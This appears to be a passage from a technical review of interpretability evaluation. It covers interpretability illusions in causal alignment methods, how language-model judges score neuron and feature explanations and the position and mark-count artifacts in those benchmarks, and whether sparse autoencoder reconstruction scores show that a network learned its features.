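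Makelov and colleagues found a direction that roughly fits this description in an MLP layer of a language model performing the indirect object identification task. They split it into a part that the layer's output weights discard and a part that affects later layers. The discarded part distinguished the two sentence patterns much better than the part that produced the effect.

Wu and colleagues' main objection, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), is that a real representation can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. An earlier layer may write a variable along any direction, and that direction need not be perpendicular to everything the next layer discards. A discarded component therefore doesn't prove that there is an illusion.

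That objection is sound, but it does not help with the two-coordinate example, where d never varies on real inputs. A better test is whether the part that later layers read also carries the information without an intervention. A simple way to check is to copy the whole activation from the source. In the example, this changes c but leaves d at 0, so the output stays the same, even though copying only the diagonal part changes it.

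In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use this comparison for learned directions in general. They prove that the effects of copying an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole activation, as long as the effects are roughly proportional to the changes. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the diagonal part raises d by 1 and the perpendicular part lowers it by 1.

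Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the effect grows. When they instead trained it to match the effect of switching the whole input, the excess just before the output mostly disappeared across fourteen models. IIA can miss the excess because a larger effect does not change the score once the output has switched to the predicted answer.

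*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can make a network appear to use a variable it doesn't use, even when neither of the two directions involved is dormant. One direction must separate the inputs by some property, and the other must steer the output. If the inputs form tight enough groups, an invertible linear map can connect the two directions, whether or not the network does. The paper also proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

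They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent language model should follow, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "the woman next to the counter" would be followed by "are". They used a rotation followed by an invertible linear transformation of two coordinates. On Pythia-1B, swapping one of these coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb's number, including in held-out sentences. Copying the whole activation would show that the model doesn't follow this rule, since "woman" is as singular as "man".

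Their other example is a variable that researchers had considered plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so it has to carry one. Replacing this carry with that of 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Three checks suggest that it had not found the model's own carry:

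- The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement in number between subject and verb, the two directions could be lined up.
- The researchers could use the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10.
- Removing both coordinates from the activation lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. About 45% of all pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so losing the only copy of this variable should have done far more damage.

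Language models sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the last check is not conclusive by itself. But all three checks together are strong evidence that the map had connected two directions that the model uses separately.

Another possible limit is to require edited activations to resemble natural ones. This would block the map that aligned network A, which depended on activations that no input produces. Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), found that common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can activate pathways that the network does not normally use. They added a training penalty that reduces the divergence, but had no general way to identify the harmful kind. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up that problem and notes that in a real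 network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Staying within the natural range would not be enough because, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out, a swap can produce an activation that the model often reaches, but never from the input in question.

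## How much of an explanation's score comes from the language model that judges it?

A language-model judge relies mainly on general knowledge, unlike a probe or an alignment map. It needs that knowledge to apply an explanation such as "musical instruments" to a text about a cello.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic procedure for writing and scoring such explanations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the three models it involves. The subject model is the one under study, in this case GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers ran it on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. The explainer read these texts and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. The simulator used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity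 on test texts. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator for all 307,200 neurons.

Researchers now use similar procedures for the features of sparse autoencoders. They call the judge a *scorer*, and a simulator is one kind of scorer.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose a feature activates on the names of musical instruments, and its explanation is "musical instruments". One of two test texts activates the feature, and the other is chosen at random.

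In *simulation*, the scorer predicts an activity level from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the actual activity a and the predicted activity p over all tokens of all test texts:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²),

where ā and p̄ are averages. The table treats each word as one token.

| | "He tuned cellos all day" | "The bus was late again" | Correlation |
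|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| Stronger simulator | 0, 4, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.88 |
| Weaker simulator | 0, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |

For the stronger simulator, r = 54.4/√(57.6 × 65.6) ≈ 0.88. Both simulators receive the same correct explanation, but the weaker one classifies a cello as an instrument with less confidence, so it gives the explanation a lower score.

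*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced tests that need only yes-or-no answers and cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. In *detection*, the scorer sees whole texts and marks which ones activate the feature, without having to find the active word. The right answers here are yes for the cellos and no for the bus.

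In *fuzzing*, the scorer reads a text with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. The right answer is yes for "He tuned «cellos» all day" and no for "«The» bus was «late» again". Some versions also mark the wrong tokens in an activating text, as in "He «tuned» cellos all day".

A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive items the scorer accepts and the share of negative items it rejects. A scorer that accepts 18 of 20 positives and rejects 4 of 5 negatives gets (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85. A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5.

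The same explanation can score very differently on different tests. Paulo and colleagues report that the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell links from other text, while the simulator had to predict which parts of each link were active. Another explanation named the right kind of verb but was vague about the contexts, and it scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. People's ratings of 81 explanations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

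### Does a stronger scorer give higher scores?

Paulo and colleagues also gave the same explanations to three different scorers. The table shows the median scores.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The appendix puts this comparison under a heading about explainers, but the text and table are about scorers. A separate table compares explainers, and its fuzzing and detection results for Llama 8B are identical to those in the scorer table, including the ranges around the medians. Two different experiments are unlikely to match exactly, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

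Paulo and colleagues conclude that larger scorers give higher scores on average, and that simulation, the more complex task, benefits most from a strong model. The two strongest scorers fit the second conclusion, since they differ on simulation but hardly at all on fuzzing. But Claude's lead over Llama 8B is proportionally no larger on simulation than on fuzzing after subtracting chance. Claude scores 27% higher on simulation (0.33 against 0.26) and 30% higher on fuzzing (0.26 above chance against 0.20).

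The scores do depend on the explanation. When Paulo and colleagues paired features with random explanations, median scores fell to 0.51 on fuzzing and detection and to −0.02 on simulation. A scorer adds almost nothing to the score without a relevant explanation, but its ability affects how high a relevant explanation scores.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' individual judgements with those of GPT-4o. Each model rated whether a text expresses a concept clearly, partly or not at all. For texts that GPT-4o rated as clear examples, agreement rose from 21% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 70% with 3 billion, 86% with 8 billion and 93% with 70 billion. The smallest model gave a valid answer only 9% of the time. For partial examples, no model agreed with GPT-4o more than 45% of the time. These figures measure agreement with one strong judge, which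 can itself be wrong.

If a weak scorer lowered every score by the same amount, researchers could still use it to compare explanations. The evidence on whether such comparisons hold up is limited but fairly reassuring. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI reported that scores change with the size of the scorer but correlate across sizes, and suggested that a calibration curve could convert one scorer's results into another's. None of these studies shows a weak scorer reversing a ranking of explanations.

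A weak scorer could reverse the ranking of two explanations, though. Suppose a feature is active only on noble gases, and the candidate explanations are "noble gases" and "chemical elements". A weak scorer might classify xenon as an element but not as a noble gas, so it would give the less accurate explanation the higher score. A strong scorer would match xenon to both explanations. But it would probably score them equally, because random test texts rarely mention elements like iron or copper, for which the broader explanation is wrong. Ranking the explanations correctly takes both a strong scorer and difficult negative examples.

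Some researchers train the scorer instead of using a larger one. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, found that a simulator that relies on prompting alone has to be large, and so needed too much compute for their purposes. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict real activations from descriptions. They used this simulator to choose the best of 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and trained an explainer on the chosen descriptions.

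The resulting descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. However, Choi and colleagues had used the same kind of score to train the explainer and select its descriptions, which gives the automatic descriptions an advantage. Puri and colleagues checked these descriptions with their own measures. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average on two measures, and worse on purity, which measures whether the neuron responds strongly only to the described concept. Puri and colleagues attribute the lower purity to the explainer's training on simulation scores.

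### Scoring without the explanation

A scorer might also succeed because of how researchers built the test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested this with *explanation-free rules*, which answer based on how a test item was built and ignore both the explanation and the words of the text.

The main data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their explanations and scores. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 20 positive and 5 negative items.

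Each positive item is a window of 17 tokens cut around the feature's strongest activation, and in 91.3% of these items the peak is on the ninth token. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, which nearly always includes the ninth. In negative items, it marks random positions but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall on the same positions and almost never on the ninth.

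A rule that answers yes when the ninth token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. In the two fuzzing items above, the equivalent rule is to answer yes when the third word is marked, which gets both right without any knowledge of instruments.

Another rule only counts the marks, which averaged 3.6 on negative items and 1.9 on positive items. It answers yes whenever the count differs from the number used for negatives, and its balanced accuracy is 0.969.

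Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. A wrong guess about the seed would change the positions of the marks in negative items. If those positions were completely random, the centre rule would score 0.880 on average and beat the stored scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, about what chance would produce. The counting rule's result is more secure because it does not depend on the seed.

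Chen also gives a limit on how well any such rule can do. Let TV be the total variation distance between the marks on positive and negative items, which is 0 when they follow the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. Then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV).

If researchers copied the marks for each negative item from a randomly chosen positive item, TV would be 0, and every rule that uses only the marks would score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test with it.

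Centred windows also make simulation easier, because predictions based only on a word's position can score well without using the explanation. In the cello example, predicting activity on the third word of every text gives a correlation of 0.67, the same as the weaker simulator. Over Neuronpedia's 500 features, predicting activity only on the centre token gives an average of 0.732. Two scorers that read the explanations averaged 0.478 and 0.386 on about 50 features with stored windows.

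Other test sets have different weaknesses. In newer Neuronpedia runs for the Gemma model, the windows are longer and the peak can be anywhere in them. The centre rule is nearly useless there (0.552), but the counting rule reaches 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers. SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, shows its texts without marks, so rules about marks do not apply.

In OpenAI's original simulation data, the order of the texts is a clue to each neuron's activity, because the files list its five most activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 could not have used this clue because it did not see the order. Chen also chose this rule after looking at the data.

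The rule works because simulation combines two skills, telling which texts activate the neuron and finding the active tokens within a text. Chen separates them with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' actual and predicted averages. η² is the share of the actual activity's variance that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token in a text the same value can score at most η. In the cello example, η² = 6.4/57.6, so predicting activity on every word of the first text and none of the second gives a correlation of 0.33. For OpenAI's data, η averages 0.288, so predicting only the neuron's average activity on each text would score higher than GPT-4.

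The same formula helps compare scorers. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons, 0.037 above GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from distinguishing texts rather than tokens. Jev had no lead when measured by rank correlation. Two small open models of the same type did no better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones.

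### Did the scorers use these clues?

The scorers did not necessarily use a clue just because it was in the data. Chen looked for fuzzing items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three large scorers. Eleven were positive items with no mark in the centre, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were negative items with a mark in the centre, and all three scorers correctly rejected every one. The scorers showed no sign of following the centre mark, though 16 items are too few to rule it out. They tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was more accurate, so Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

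Chen then built a simulation test without the position clue. For 49 features, it used ordinary web text cut into 64-token windows, with the peak at a random position. Always guessing the same position, even the best one chosen with hindsight, now scored only 0.015.

| Scorer | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

When the explanations are shuffled so that each feature gets another feature's explanation, both scorers lose nearly all of their score, which is good evidence that they use the explanation. The choice of scorer still matters a great deal, since Llama gets only 59% of Jev's score from the same explanations and texts. Llama also does no better than a rule that scores 0.171 by using the true activations to pick the best position for each feature.

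Chen trained a small language model with 22.7 million parameters to predict which tokens were active, using the flawed, centred windows of 360 features. The model trained with explanations scored 0.526 on 100 new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the randomly cut windows, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

The small model could not have memorised the 100 new features. It had probably learned where the peak usually is, and perhaps which words tend to activate features in general. Removing the explanation only at test time would have hidden this, because the model trained with explanations then kept just 12% of its score. That model had never seen a blank explanation in training, so the drop does not show that it needed explanations to do well. Researchers who train their own simulators, as Choi and colleagues did, could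 also train a second copy without explanations as a control.

The position clue may affect the level of scores more than the ranking of features. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the centred windows to 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, although the two sets also differ in length and in their share of inactive texts. Jev's scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.732, compared with 0.512 between its scores on the centred windows and the centre rule's scores. Chen concluded, using a criterion fixed in advance, that the test had not shown any harm to the ranking. The test covered only 49 features and one scorer, so a partial reordering could have gone unnoticed.

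### High scores that fail stricter tests

Even a scorer that applies the explanation correctly cannot detect errors that no test example exposes. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-2 work reports that most explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations on examples chosen to expose mistakes.

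For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the examples that the explanation covered (precision), and the explanation covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron (recall). One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

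Huang and colleagues show how an overly broad explanation can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and the explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. The error shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A more capable scorer would not help when "2001" is missing from all ten texts. A test that samples both years equally would give the explanation a precision of 50%.

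Huang and colleagues' test is also stricter because it counts any activity above zero, while the original explanations describe the texts on which a neuron is most active. Some of the low recall therefore comes from weak activity that the explanations were not meant to cover. The correlation between the original scores and the new ones was −0.1, but this is weak evidence about simulation scores in general, because every explanation in the sample had originally scored between 0.8 and 1.

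This test also depends on a language model's abilities. GPT-3.5 made mistakes on explanations about spelling because it does not receive text as individual letters, so Huang and colleagues used a simple program for those explanations. They checked the examples by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

A further experiment shows how a trained grader can hide the difference between good and bad explanations. Huang and colleagues matched each explanation with one or more neurons and trained a linear probe to predict from those neurons' activity whether a text fitted the explanation. The table compares the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for neurons whose own explanations were similar in meaning to the one being tested and for neurons chosen at random.

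| Neurons | Chosen at random | Chosen by explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1, with probe | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 4, with probe | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16, with probe | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The advantage of choosing neurons by explanation shrinks from 0.56 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues suggest that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. But the probe can also extract a lot of information from 16 random neurons, so its high score is weak evidence for the explanations.

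Finally, Huang and colleagues swapped the neurons' activity between inputs, as researchers do when they test alignment maps. If a group of neurons carries the year, for example, the swap should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though neurons explained as responding to numbers had somewhat more. Neurons chosen because their activity matched the relevant words had much larger effects, so there were useful groups of neurons that the explanations had not identified.

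### How much do the other choices matter?

The choice of test examples can also change a score by chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores vary when researchers change parts of the procedure that should make little difference: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. The study used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores on sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

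They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²(between features) / (σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature)).

If the features' stable scores have a variance of 0.01, and repeated scoring of the same feature adds 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. Values below 0.5 count as poor. ICC estimates can be slightly negative when the features' stable scores don't differ. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

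| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

On both models, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw of examples overlapped with the top ten in another draw about as much as chance would predict. Detection is the most stable test overall.

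The last row comes closest to measuring the scorer's own contribution, because a paraphrase changes an explanation's wording but keeps its meaning. Paraphrasing hardly changes simulation and detection scores, but it does change fuzzing scores, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

Together, the four choices accounted for more variance than the autoencoder's architecture, which is often what researchers want to evaluate, on every test and both models. Often a single choice accounted for more than architecture did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

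Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text, but scores were unstable between them too. Averages over many features were steadier than individual features' scores. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections.

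All of these results came from one scorer, Gemini Flash. Keeping the scorer fixed makes comparisons between autoencoders fairer, but it leaves the scorer's share of the variance unmeasured, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. Chen's results suggest that this share could be substantial. With the same explanations and texts, switching from Jev to Llama 8B lowered the average simulation score by 0.137. That is close to the difference of 0.138 that van der Ben and colleagues found between the highest and lowest average simulation scores across their four collections of text.

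## What does a good reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder show?

Researchers grade a sparse autoencoder before anyone explains its features, by how well it rebuilds the network's activations. The reconstruction of an activation h is ĥ = Dz + b, where z holds the coefficients, D is the dictionary and b is a constant vector. The standard objective is to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some newer designs limit the number of nonzero coefficients directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k largest for each activation.

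The training objective doesn't measure what a dictionary entry means or how the network uses it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) points out that researchers assume a dictionary that reconstructs well with few active entries will correspond to the network's own features.

### Two scores for a reconstruction

The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) compares the error with that of always predicting the mean activation h̄:

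FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

*Loss recovered* measures the effect on the network's predictions. Researchers replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions, run the rest of the network, and compare the damage with that of setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstructed − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original).

If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstructions and 8.0 with zeros, loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96. The score looks excellent partly because zeroing a layer raises the loss so much. If losses are measured in natural logarithms, a rise of 0.2 means the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by 18%.

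To see how FVE works, suppose a network uses one coordinate to store whether a text is in French and another for whether it is about law. The four possible activations, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), are equally common. Their mean is (½,½), and each lies at a squared distance of ½ from it. The table leaves out b and compares dictionaries built from three possible entries: "French" (1,0), "legal" (0,1) and the diagonal between them.

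| Dictionary | Entries allowed to be active | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| French, legal | 1 | 0.50 |
| French, diagonal | 1 | 0.75 |
| French, legal, diagonal | 1 | 1.00 |
| French, legal | 2 | 1.00 |

The first dictionary reconstructs the French legal text (1,1) as (1,0), a squared error of 1. The average squared error is ¼, so FVE is 1 − ¼/½ = 0.5. Replacing "legal" with the diagonal raises FVE, even though the dictionary loses one of the two directions the network uses.

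The last two dictionaries both get a perfect score. But in the one with three entries, a French legal text activates only the diagonal entry, so the "French" entry is inactive on some French texts. Allowing more active entries does not always prevent this, because the penalty is lower for the diagonal. Rebuilding (1,1) from the two true directions takes coefficients that add up to 2, while the diagonal needs a single coefficient of √2 ≈ 1.41.

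### Where a linear decoder gets its capacity

The decoder only takes weighted sums, so unlike an MLP probe, it cannot compute an exclusive-or. Its capacity depends on how many entries the dictionary has and how many can be active at once, because each activation can use a different selection. There are about 2²⁶⁶ ways to choose 32 entries from 4,096. Doubling the dictionary raises this to about 2²⁹⁸, and doubling the number of active entries instead raises it to about 2⁴⁷¹.

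A larger dictionary can always match a smaller one by leaving the extra entries unused, so enlarging the dictionary never raises the lowest achievable error. In practice, how much a larger dictionary helps depends on the sizes compared. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained a very small autoencoder on the language model Pythia-1B, with twice as many entries as the activation has dimensions and only 4 active. It was clearly worse on both reconstruction scores than their usual design, which has 64 times as many entries as dimensions and 32 active, but explanations of its features scored about as well. On Pythia-160M, varying the dictionary from 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions, with 16 or 32 entries active, made little difference to any of the scores.

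A larger dictionary also changes what the entries respond to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a one-layer transformer. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three such features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts.

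Some of this splitting is informative. Of the three base64 features, one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and the third responded to strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. By contrast, many features in the smallest dictionaries fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, these split into features for "P" in particular contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that small dictionaries summarise an ideal set of fine-grained features. If they are right, no dictionary size is simply correct, and a better reconstruction may only divide the same concepts more finely.

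### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether high scores depend on anything the network has learned. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each model:

- The model at step 0, with the weights it had before training.
- A re-randomised model, in which every weight matrix contains Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
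- A re-randomised model that keeps its trained token embeddings.
- A noise control, which keeps the trained weights but replaces a token's embedding with fresh Gaussian noise each time the token appears, so that "dog" has no consistent vector.

The autoencoders reconstructed the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The researchers picked 100 random features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature and then scored it by fuzzing, which means judging whether marked tokens fit the explanation.

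On the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. FVE was also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks, and often far lower for the control. The re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, perhaps because re-randomising keeps the scale of the trained weights. Loss recovered is not a useful measure for the random networks, because they predict text very badly with or without the reconstruction.

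Networks with random weights succeed, but the noise control fails even though its weights are trained. Both scores therefore seem to depend mainly on each token having a consistent vector, which a random network provides just as well as a trained one.

### Why would a random network score well?

Heap and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, since any given passage involves only a few of the many possible concepts, and a random network preserves it. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Fs + noise, where the columns of F are feature directions and s is a list of mostly zero coefficients. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

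Wx = (WF)s + W × noise.

The directions have changed, but the same few coefficients are active, so an autoencoder can still find a sparse description.

The second possible cause is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Autoencoders needed far less activity to reconstruct the structured data than the noise. After both passed through a small MLP with random weights, the difference nearly disappeared, which suggests that the MLP's output is fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP. The researchers leave open which cause matters more in transformers.

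Results from board games offer some support for the first cause. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike concepts in language, don't have to be rare in the input.

### A measure that separates trained from random

Very different features can get similar scores. Heap and colleagues took the texts that activate a feature most and calculated the share of the feature's total activity that falls on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is 0 bits for a feature that fires only on "trainers" and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight different tokens.

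The average entropy rises from layer to layer in trained networks, but in the randomised networks it is generally lower and does not rise in this way. Features in the randomised networks mostly respond to one or a few tokens, even in late layers, which makes them easy to explain and score. For instance, a feature from the middle of a step-0 model has "trainers" as the active token in all its top examples, whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes.

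Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, since the noise control has consistently high entropy but features that nobody can explain. It is more useful alongside the fuzzing score. In randomised networks, features that respond to many different tokens tend to have poor fuzzing scores. Only the trained network has features that respond to many different tokens and still fit their explanations.

This helps reconcile the result with an earlier one. Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with random weights, and found its features much less interpretable than those of the trained network. Many fired on single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for small randomised models, with a narrower gap between randomised and trained models at larger sizes. The choice of activations may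 matter too. Bricken and colleagues used the activations inside an MLP, whereas the residual stream carries each token's embedding into every later layer, where an autoencoder can easily pick it up.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, some researchers accept the results but attribute part of the overlap to the scoring procedure. Single-token features are very easy to explain, which supports this view. But Heap and colleagues found similar overlap with detection scores, so the problem is not limited to fuzzing.

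Another possible defence is that the autoencoders described the activations correctly, because text has real sparse structure and a random network preserves it. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained networks. The defence is reasonable, but accepting it means that a good score alone does not show that the network learned anything. The same problem arises when probes accurately tag parts of speech from an untrained network.

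Good reconstruction doesn't show that the network uses a feature, so that evidence has to come from other tests. Bricken and colleagues, for example, subtracted a feature for Arabic script from the activations, and the network became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder's training never used the network's predictions, so this effect is independent evidence that the feature matters to the network.

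### How many true features do autoencoders recover?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers also test autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time, the ideal settings for this data.

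When all features were equally common, three of the four designs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but found almost none of the true directions. For one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any entry. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four designs reached an FVE of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

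Much of the gap between the two numbers arises because some features are active far more often than others. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance while missing nearly all of the features.

This test is hard because, by the rough rule that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use, recovering 20 active concepts out of 3,200 takes about 20 × ln(160) ≈ 102 dimensions, and the data had 100. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the directions could be learned when all were equally common, but the low figures may not carry over to language models. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly concludes, from theory and experiment, that autoencoders generally fail to recover every feature unless the true features are extremely sparse.

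*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The autoencoders have 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of true features, because this is probably also the case for autoencoders trained on language models. Their ranking by reconstruction was nearly the reverse of their ranking by feature quality. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which must also reconstruct each activation using only the first part of its dictionary, had poor FVE but matched the true features best. Its entries detected their matching features with an F1 score of at most about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression probes trained on the true labels.

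The best reconstructions came from matching pursuit, which picks one entry at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. This encoder can compute more than the usual one, which takes a single weighted sum per entry, but its entries matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, FVE rose for matching pursuit but fell for the other designs. Matching pursuit's match with the true features also got worse, because it used its extra capacity to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly out of a related worry that a stronger method might recover features the network itself cannot access.

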